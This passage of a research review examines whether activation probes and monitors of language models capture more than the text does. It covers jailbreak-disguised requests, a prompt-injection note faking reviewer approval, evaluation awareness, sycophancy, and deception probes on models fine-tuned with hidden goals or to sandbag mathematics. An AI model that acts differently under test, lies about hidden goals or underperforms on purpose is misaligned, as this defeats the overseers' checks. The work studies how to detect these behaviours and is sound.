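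An AUROC near zero means that harmful prompts almost always score below harmless ones. Multiplying every score by −1 turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so an AUROC of 0.10 becomes 0.90. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts must therefore still have differed after the prompts were altered, but the probes gave that difference the wrong sign.

Luo and colleagues trained a score for harmful intent on a model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on others, and applied it to 100 harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks. Of these, 27 got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B. The score ranked the successful attacks mostly below the failed ones (AUROC 0.220), because it measured how harmful a request looks, and the attacks that worked tended to look less harmful. A classifier trained on the outcomes reached 0.930 using the same internal features, so they did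 contain information about success.

Keyword counting alone does not explain the result of the word-removal experiment, because a pure keyword counter with no keywords left would give every prompt the same score and get 0.5. A probe might give a large positive weight to words like "kill" and small negative weights to other features of the harmful prompts. Suppose the word adds 5 points, the other features subtract 1, and harmless prompts score 0. A harmful prompt then scores 4 with the word and −1 without it, so removing the word reverses the ranking. The deletion may also create a new cue if harmful prompts lose more words than harmless ones and so become shorter or less grammatical.

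Deletion also tends to remove the meaning. Without "kill", the question "How can I kill a person?" becomes "How can I a person?", and no reader could tell what the user intends. Even a probe that detected the meaning of the original question would fail on this version. Ciphers are a better test, because they change the familiar words but preserve the meaning for a model that can read them. He and colleagues report that probes trained on base models still reached AUROCs of up to 0.989 on models fine-tuned with character-level ciphers, so those probes can't have depended on the literal spelling of the words.

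Another approach is to leave misleading words in place. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that predict which capabilities an assistant needs to handle a query, such as the ability to change something in the outside world. The researchers tested the probes and several text classifiers on ordinary queries and on 220 queries with deceptive surface cues. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts of the label were right. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

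| Method | Ordinary queries | Deceptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Text embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The deceptive cues lowered every method's score, but the probe's lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points to 22. The probe had therefore learned more than these classifiers could extract from the text, though a stronger classifier might close the gap.

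### Training on matched pairs

*The Illusion of Intent* also tests probes on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which avoids deleting meaning. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these pairs. The paper proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which also trains probes on such pairs. In a preliminary pilot, the new probes did substantially better on them than standard ones.

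Contrastive training rewards a probe for separating the two members of a pair. A common version minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_{\text{harmful}}-x_{\text{harmless}})}\right)$$

where *w* is the probe's weight vector and the two *x* terms are the activations for the two prompts. The loss depends only on the difference between the activations, so whatever the prompts share cancels out. If both use the same frame, and the activations represent it in the same way, giving weight to the frame does not reduce the loss. The penalty on large weights then pushes that weight towards zero.

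The probe's offset *b* also cancels, so this form of training improves the ranking within pairs but does not set a threshold, which researchers still have to choose on separate data. Ordinary classification on the matched pairs does learn an offset, and each harmless twin penalizes reliance on the shared frame. Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs for three models and found that they could recover the distinction that the original probes had failed to make clearly. The activations contained the necessary information, but training on the broad data had not led the probes to use it.

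Matching the two classes on one feature can leave other features that predict the label. In ordinary prompt-injection data, attacks and harmless examples also differ in formatting and in where they occur in the conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* therefore adds two kinds of harmless example to the training data for each formatted attack, the clean twin and a harmless request with the same formatting and position. The training data also includes every moment from conversations without attacks, so that position alone no longer predicts the label.

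Such examples may help only with prompts like themselves. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) studied two text classifiers fine-tuned to detect prompt injection, which often flagged harmless prompts about security. Adding 419 hand-picked harmless examples to their training data removed false alarms on similar, template-like prompts but did not solve the problem on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. Testing on more pairs made the same way would not have revealed this, so contrastive probes also need an out-of-distribution test.

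### Separating a test from the format of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for safety because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only during tests. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as a list of four answers, so a probe that has only learned to recognise multiple-choice questions could be mistaken for one that detects evaluation awareness.

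In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual) separately, which gave four groups of prompts. The casual test prompts are opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues. To make real prompts look like benchmark questions, Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite suitable ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

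Devbunova then trained two kinds of linear probe on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and casual user prompts, matched for length. The paired probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of each group that the layer 24 probes classified as tests.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
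|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts | Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT prompts, rewritten | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications follow the format almost exactly. Style made little difference, since the probe classified almost none of the user prompts as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark structure. Devbunova also found that some rewrites accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

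Both probes used the same model and the same layer, so the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% comes from the change in training data. The activations contained enough information to separate the four groups, but the standard probe could solve its training task from format alone, so it did not have to use that information. Its failure is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a representation of being tested.

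The paired probe's success is weak evidence that such a representation exists. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so it could have learned the style of each source. MuTual openings are lines of dialogue, and an isolated line may contain no sign that it comes from a test. DeepSeek-V3 produced all the rewritten prompts but none of the original benchmark questions. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as real use, although both are test sets. A probe that had learned to recognise tests in general should have flagged at least some of them.

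A text classifier might therefore match the paired probe by learning the same differences between sources. Devbunova did not include a text-only baseline. By the data processing inequality, the activations cannot contain more information about these labels than the text does.

A June 2026 follow-up by Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models directly whether prompts from Devbunova's four groups were tests. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on the controlled prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Like the standard probe, both models usually recognised benchmark questions as tests but also called the rewritten user prompts tests.

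These results do not show that the paired probe found something a text reader could not, because the probe trained on labelled examples from the four groups and the models received none. Nayan and colleagues list classifiers based on surface features among their methods but report no scores for them on this data. They also tested probes trained on a different set of contrasting prompts. On Devbunova's data, ten such probes for Gemma models reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at their best layers and averaged 0.46 to 0.60 across all layers. These probes had not trained on the same four sources, and they did not reproduce the near-perfect separation.

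Nayan and colleagues argue that a model's internal signal survives format changes that disrupt its answers. They tested this with questions about whether a model is under developer oversight. As the wording around the questions changed, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But each change added the same text to every prompt, such as a request to answer in a fixed format or a statement that the model was being tested. This left the original questions intact, including any words that predicted the label. AUROC will also barely change if the added text shifts all the probe's scores by a similar amount.

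Text readers do much better on longer records of real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts of chats and coding sessions, some from evaluations and some from deployment, and the models separated the two with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. When six models judged each other's deployment transcripts, which model had written a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Having another model rewrite the last part of each conversation did not remove this effect.

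Stricter matching can remove differences in authorship and format, but the text may still reveal the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request, and the other presents it as a test, for example by mentioning a benchmark. The words that differ between the two are the evidence of a test, so a reader can tell the prompts apart.

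## Experiments that withhold the model's original computation

To test whether a detector needs the activations from the run that produced the original behaviour, researchers can keep the content of the conversation, replace the run, and measure how well the detector still predicts that behaviour. Rewriting a prompt instead tests whether a detector depends on particular words.

### Did the hint change the answer?

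Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, using monitors that predict whether a hint changed a model's answer. Their main data came from Scruples, a collection of forum posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. The model answers A for yes or B for no, without written reasoning, once with the post alone and once with the user's own opinion added as a hint. The label is positive if the model agrees with the user only when the opinion is included, a simple form of sycophancy.

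The researchers dropped every case in which the model rejected the hint. In the remaining cases the answer agrees with the hint, so comparing the two does not reveal the label. A monitor has to work out what the model would have answered without the hint. The text still determines that answer in principle, by the argument about fixed models above, so the experiment measures how easily a monitor can recover it.

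Each monitor is a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to the model itself. It is switched on only after the model has answered, when the model is asked in a new message whether its answer would have changed without the hint. The adapter can't alter how the model processed the post, but it can use what the model stored at every layer for every token, which makes it more flexible than a probe on one layer.

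Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original run and three more on altered versions of it:

- In the paraphrased version, another language model rewrites the post in different words.
- The serialized version copies the whole exchange word for word into a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what.
- The system-prompted version keeps the conversation as it was but adds an opening instruction, which explains that this is a replay of an earlier run.

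Each monitor was trained and tested on its own version, but the labels for all of them came from the original run. The table gives the mean AUROC over five random splits of the data.

| Input | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
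| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Logit margin of the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model's own report, untrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The logit margin is the log-probability of the other answer minus that of the hinted one in the original run. A model that only narrowly prefers the hinted answer would probably have answered differently without the hint. The margin alone does nearly as well as the trained monitors on Qwen3-32B.

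The original run leads the strongest control by between 0.004 and 0.014. The 95% interval for this lead includes zero for only one of the four models, Gemma 4 12B. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the five splits reuse the same data. Still, the scores are so close to the maximum that a small lead can matter. On Qwen3-32B, the lead of 0.014 is about a third of the gap between the serialized control and a perfect score.

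Paraphrasing lowers the score much more, by 0.07 to 0.10, but we can't attribute all of that drop to the missing run, because the new wording can also change the model's verdict on the post. For Qwen3-14B, about 172 of 985 test examples had different labels in the two wordings. In those cases, a monitor on the paraphrased version reads a run in which the model behaved differently from the run the monitor has to predict. The serialized and system-prompted versions keep the wording, so they are cleaner tests.

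Oldfield and colleagues trained even the "original" monitors on replays, feeding the recorded tokens back through the model to rebuild its activations. These monitors did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live runs. Anyone who has the weights and the exact conversation can therefore regenerate the original run.

### Can the monitors read activations at all?

A small gap between the original run and the controls could mean either that the original run adds little or that the monitors are bad at reading activations. A monitor that could recover only the words of the conversation would score about the same on the original and serialized versions, whatever else the activations contained.

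Oldfield and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, a task on which a working monitor should succeed. They took a random vector *z* and added it to Qwen3-14B's activations at the answer token, two-thirds of the way through the layers:

$$h' = h + s\lambda z,\qquad s\in\{-1,+1\}$$

Here *λ* is the strength of the injection, and *s* is a sign chosen at random for each example. The monitors had to report the sign. It doesn't depend on the post, the hint or the answer, so a text reader can't do better than chance. The monitors recovered the sign, which shows that they can detect something present only in the activations.

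Without such a check, we could not learn anything about the activations from a null result, since a broken monitor would produce one too. But a monitor that passes the check could still miss natural signs of sycophancy. The injected vector is the same in every example and always at the same token, whereas any trace left by sycophancy may be faint or spread over many tokens. The researchers varied *λ*, but nobody knows where a natural signal would fall on that scale. They also ran the check on only one of the four models.

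### Examples whose label flips under paraphrase

The paraphrased runs also helped identify harder test examples. Oldfield and colleagues had kept only posts on which the model followed the hint in both wordings. If a post's label still differed between wordings, the model's answer without the hint must have changed, so the model was probably close to undecided. Such posts made up between 13% and 17% of the test examples. Every monitor read the original wording in this comparison.

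All the methods did worse on these examples, and the logit margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the stable examples. Monitors trained on the original run had the highest average score for all four models, often with a much larger lead than on the full test set. The original run must therefore contain usable information beyond the logit margin.

Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know what that information is. A replay in a new format may nudge a nearly undecided model, as a paraphrase does, so that its activations reflect a slightly different judgement. The subsets have only 126 to 172 test examples per split, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

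In a second task, a model acting as an agent retrieved a proposed change to a program and decided whether to accept it. The retrieved data included a prompt injection, a note claiming that a human reviewer had already approved the change and telling the model to accept it. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. The two larger models accepted almost everything or rejected almost everything, so only the smaller ones gave usable data.

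| Input | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| System-prompted | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Serialized | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Logit margin of the answer | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The original-run monitor again beats the best control by about 0.01, and by more on the examples whose label flips. The serialized version is a less careful control here because it also omits the tool-use instructions. The logit margin is almost useless for Qwen3-14B but beats every monitor for Gemma 4 12B, although the interval for its lead over the original-run monitor includes zero. Oldfield and colleagues suspect that the Gemma monitors had too little training data, about 2,600 examples compared with about 5,500 for the Qwen monitors.

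In a final experiment, on Qwen3-14B, the monitor read a run that contained no hint and predicted whether a hint would have changed the answer. Access to the original run also helped here, so the advantage does not depend on observing the model follow a hint.

### Using another model's activations

All three controls rerun the same model, so a monitor on the serialized version still has the target's weights and everything they contain about how the target judges such posts. The small gap shows that the original run adds little for someone who already has the model, but testing whether an outsider with only the text could do as well requires using a different model as the predictor.

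Ashuach and colleagues made this comparison when predicting whether answers were correct. The target's own activations had a small advantage, and only on factual questions on which the two models disagreed. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from recalling particular facts.

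They trained the probes on all the questions and restricted only the test set to disagreements. If they had trained only on disagreements, the outside probe could have learned to predict its own model's success and reverse the answer.

However, testing on disagreements also handicaps the outside probe. During training, signs that the outside model will succeed are good evidence that the target will too, because the two usually agree. On the disagreements, the target fails whenever the outside model succeeds, so those signs mislead the probe. The target's lead on these questions is evidence that activations contain model-specific signs of success, but we shouldn't expect an equally large lead on an ordinary mix of questions. Oldfield and colleagues' flipped examples are fairer to the serialized and system-prompted monitors, because neither reads the paraphrased run used to select the examples.

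Gemma 2 9B was the exception on the full test sets, where its own probe led by about 0.02 on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success. They may represent questions better, which would help in predicting any model's success.

Results also depend on whether researchers retrain the probe for the outside model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes probes that identify the important steps in a model's written reasoning. A probe trained on the model GPT-OSS was 78% accurate on one mathematics dataset. When researchers aligned four other models' activations with GPT-OSS's and applied the probe to them, it was only 50% to 55% accurate. Either the models represent importance differently or the alignment was poor. New probes trained on the other models' activations might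 have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a related objection to experiments in which models explain activations in words. A model often explains its own activations better than another model can, but this could be only because the other model first has to learn to translate them into its own vector space.

### Predictors that read only the transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, compared activation tools with a text reader. They searched for odd behaviour in models' responses to real prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model misstated the range in only 1 of 30.

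A second language model, the predictor, then received the transcript and a description of one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. The test used edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15. In some conditions the predictor could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), a natural-language autoencoder (trained to describe activations in words), and an SAE with labelled features. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

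| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The text reader leaves room for improvement of almost 0.2, so this is not the usual ceiling effect. But some of that improvement may be impossible for any method, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

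The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Weaker clues were common, but most repeated what the transcript already showed, and some were misleading. In one case, Gemma called a tool with the streaming channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

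The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide something. Those tests are a rough positive control, but they were easier. A secret word stands out when it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is already there. The null result therefore shows that these tools did not help with this kind of question, not that the activations lack the answer.

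Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts itself better than another model does, a comparison missing from Oldfield and colleagues' experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits affect their own behaviour, and also trained each on the other's 23,944 examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. However, the training changes how a model processes its own transcript, so the self-trained models did not have access to exactly their original activations. An earlier study led by Belinda Li found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting themselves on a narrower task involving hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that a more varied task may need more training data before an advantage appears.

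Their own hint test also uses posts from Scruples. With no training on the task, Opus 4.8 caught 67% of the cases in which a hint had changed Qwen3-8B's answer and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, it caught only 32% and wrongly flagged 3%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.96 to 0.98 AUROC above, because the models and the selection of cases differ. An outside model trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison for Oldfield and colleagues' monitors.

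Li and colleagues show how an activation tool can seem to read a model's knowledge while using its own knowledge instead. They tested two methods, LIT and Patchscopes, that insert a model's activations into a second model, which then answers questions about them. Only LIT trains the second model to do this. On six kinds of factual question, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 with LIT, 0.38 with Patchscopes and 0.64 when it read only the text. Ministral 8B averaged 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68.

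Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction instead of the activations. This did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks.

To create a test that could not be solved from the text alone, the researchers fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Neither method recovered any of the attributes. They then taught the facts to the second model instead of the target. A faithful reading of the target's activations should now fail, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. The rest suggest that the second model recognised a name and answered from its own training.

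### Deception monitors

Access to a model's internals should help detect deception, because a false statement can look exactly like an honest one. In many datasets, however, the transcript reveals the deception. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites linear probes that separated deceptive from honest responses of Llama 3.3 70B with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, on data where the deception was visible in the transcript or the written reasoning. It also cites a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst where the transcript alone could not show the lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a detector relying on what the monitor already knows may catch a liar who makes a mistake, but adds little in that case.

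One way to measure the gain is the "black-to-white boost", which is how much better a text monitor performs with the probe's scores than without them. Like conditional probing, this counts only what the activations add to the text.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead tested probes and text monitors separately. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to think false. They then applied the probes to AI agents, some of which were instructed to carry out a hidden side task. On one set of agent tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. On another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, for agents running on Qwen3.5-397B, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points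 more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor using the model Kimi K3 did.

The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they received no training examples and could not see the agent's written reasoning or system prompt. The agent's activations depend on everything in its context, so part of the probes' lead may come from text that the monitors never received.

Another test removes the clues from the text. Two fine-tuned copies of a model both deny having the same hidden goal, and the denial is true for one copy and false for the other. With the written reasoning left out, a reader of the text alone cannot tell which copy is lying, but a probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was trained on ordinary lies that contradict something earlier in a conversation. It had no labels for these two copies, so it could not have memorised which one had the goal.

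Activations may not be necessary even here. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight models with hidden goals, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Like the logit margin in the hint experiment, it requires access to output probabilities but not to activations.

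The probe did badly on one of the eight, a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives other evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. But if researchers can always explain a low score by a missing belief, the test can never count against the probe. They need a way to establish what the model believes without relying on the probe's result.

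## Steering benchmarks that a written prompt can win

AxBench's steering test includes a text-only baseline, which is a prompt that asks the model to mention the concept. This prompt had a higher average score than any method Wu and colleagues compared it with.

### How AxBench scores an answer

Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions for each concept. An answer's score is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), or zero if any of them is zero:

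$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

An unsteered model usually gives a fluent, relevant answer that doesn't mention the concept. It gets 2 for fluency, 2 for fitting the instruction and 0 for the concept, so it scores 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples of steered answers from Gemma 2 9B in *Steering LLMs?*. When they steered it towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the other ratings, so it scored 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. When they steered it towards China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing. This answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for fitting the instruction, so it scored 0.

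Wu and colleagues tried 14 intervention strengths for each concept, because a weak intervention tends to leave the concept out of the answer and a strong one tends to make the answer worse. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. For the prompt baseline, they had a language model write a short text for each concept, which they then put before the user's instruction.

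| Method | Mean steering score | Mean AUROC at detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | – |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations of the prompt's tokens. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, like LoRA, although it changes activations rather than weights. The gap between prompting and "representation" methods therefore depends partly on which methods one puts in the second group.

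The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1. A mean of 0.165 therefore implies that at most 16.5% of the SAE's answers received no zero ratings. For prompting, the share was between 45% and 89%. Prompting's mean score was less than half the maximum of 2, so a better method had plenty of room to beat it.

### Why the task favours a prompt

AxBench starts from a written description of each concept. The prompt includes this description, and the judge checks the model's answer against it. A steering vector comes from labelled examples or from an SAE feature with an automatic label. If that label is wrong, a prompt based on it can still get a full score, while steering with the feature scores zero because it produces something else.

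Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompt baseline can seem unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. Larger models tend to follow instructions better. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report prompt scores of 0.731 for Gemma 2 2B, 1.075 for Gemma 2 9B, 1.486 for Gemma 3 12B and 1.547 for Gemma 3 27B. The best single steering vector they trained scored 0.606, 0.892, 1.230 and 1.269 on the same models. Its scores also rose with model size, but they trailed the prompt's on every model. The Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts and longer answers, so comparing methods on one model is safer than comparing models.

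Scoring only outputs is enough to rank ways of controlling a model, but it gives little evidence of whether a steering vector matches the model's own representation of the concept. A vector could score well just by making a few related words more likely.

High detection scores would not settle the question either, because good detectors often steer badly. The linear probe was almost the best detector in the table but the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features with labels raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same kind of split within one method, using small adapters trained to steer Gemma 2 2B on AxBench. A tenfold higher learning rate raised the adapters' steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered their AUROC as detectors from 0.607 to 0.571.

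For example, suppose one number in the activations equals the strength of the concept plus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. The best probe for detecting the concept subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves only the concept. But steering along the probe's direction raises the first number and also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with the concept. Difference-in-means would change only the first number, since the noise averages out. This may partly explain why it steers better than the probe.

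Whether a prompt is a fair comparison depends on the claim. If the goal is to make a chatbot mention baseball, prompting is a fair alternative to steering. The claim that an SAE feature represents baseball requires a different comparison, such as steering with random or mislabeled features, and the feature could do better than those even if a prompt does better still.

### Better choices of SAE feature

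Several researchers have argued that Wu and colleagues chose the wrong SAE features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model write certain words. They rarely found both properties in the same feature. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model write "school" over and over. Another did not respond to words about hair, yet amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

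To find features that affect the output, they gave each feature an output score by amplifying it while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measuring how much more likely the feature's associated tokens became. They then ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B with only the features that scored above a threshold.

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
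| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompt, reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31, three-quarters of the gain appeared in the rerun before they filtered any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features work badly, while the scores for the other methods include all the concepts. In a separate sample from all layers, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The result shows that some SAE features steer fairly well and a test that takes little compute can find them, but the feature for the concept a user wants may not be among them.

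*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the labels with tags from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each SAE feature to the tag whose posts most reliably activated it. They required at least 50 posts per tag, dropped features with a very low output score and kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features at layers 17 and 32, choosing the strength separately for each feature.

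On several forums, the features scored about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench but still below prompting. The prompts improved too, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatic description of a feature. This comparison is fairer than the one by Arad and colleagues because the features and prompts had the same targets. But the procedure still picks topics for which the SAE has a good feature, and a similar attempt with Llama 3.1 8B did not steer well.

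When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the concept rating, most of the gap between features and prompts disappeared. The features brought up the right topic, so their remaining disadvantage must come mainly from fluency and relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products but still useful for checking what a feature does. Leaving out the output score, which tests each feature's effect, made little difference, so the better labels seem to have mattered more in this setting.

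The judge also made mistakes. A feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and one labelled "training" made it fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some qualities more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

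### Interventions that beat the prompt

A prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations. If researchers recorded every activation that the prompt changed and copied it into a run without the prompt, the model would give the same answer. So some intervention on activations can always do at least as well as a given prompt. The low scores in AxBench reflect the limits of particular methods, such as adding one fixed vector at one layer.

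Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, based a steering method on this observation. They computed the difference between a model's activations on the same answer with and without the steering prompt. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas most steering methods change every token equally. They trained their method, A-PSR, to reproduce the changes that the prompt makes. It learns a direction for each layer and a rule that sets that direction's strength from the current activations.

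The table shows AxBench scores for layer 20 of each model, using concepts from the methods' training data but new instructions. RePS, a training method from Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains the intervention to make answers with the concept more likely than ordinary answers, and less likely when the intervention is negated. HyperSteer and FLAS are separate networks that take a description of the concept as input and produce the intervention.

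| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoReFT trained with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

By 2026, a written prompt no longer had the best score on this benchmark. A-PSR scored higher because its answers included the concept more often, though on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant. But A-PSR was trained to imitate the prompt, so its success shows that a simple intervention can do this, and perhaps improve on the prompt by learning only from good examples.

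Heyman and Vandeputte also compared activations directly, rather than relying on outputs. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, A-PSR's activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to those under the original prompt than the activations under paraphrases of that prompt were. Methods that steer a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, though later layers partly corrected this. A vector can therefore produce the right behaviour without changing the activations the way a prompt does.

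*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts and tested it on new ones. FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Its lead on the larger model is only 0.022, which is less than the margin of about 0.046 either side of its score on the smaller model (95% interval). *HyperSteer* (2025) was also tested on new concepts and scored slightly below prompting.

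FLAS receives the same written description as the prompt. When Jin and colleagues removed the part of FLAS that reads the description, the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.109. FLAS is a better way to turn words into changes in activations, but it does not discover concepts that nobody had named, so its score can't show that interpretability tools can discover them.

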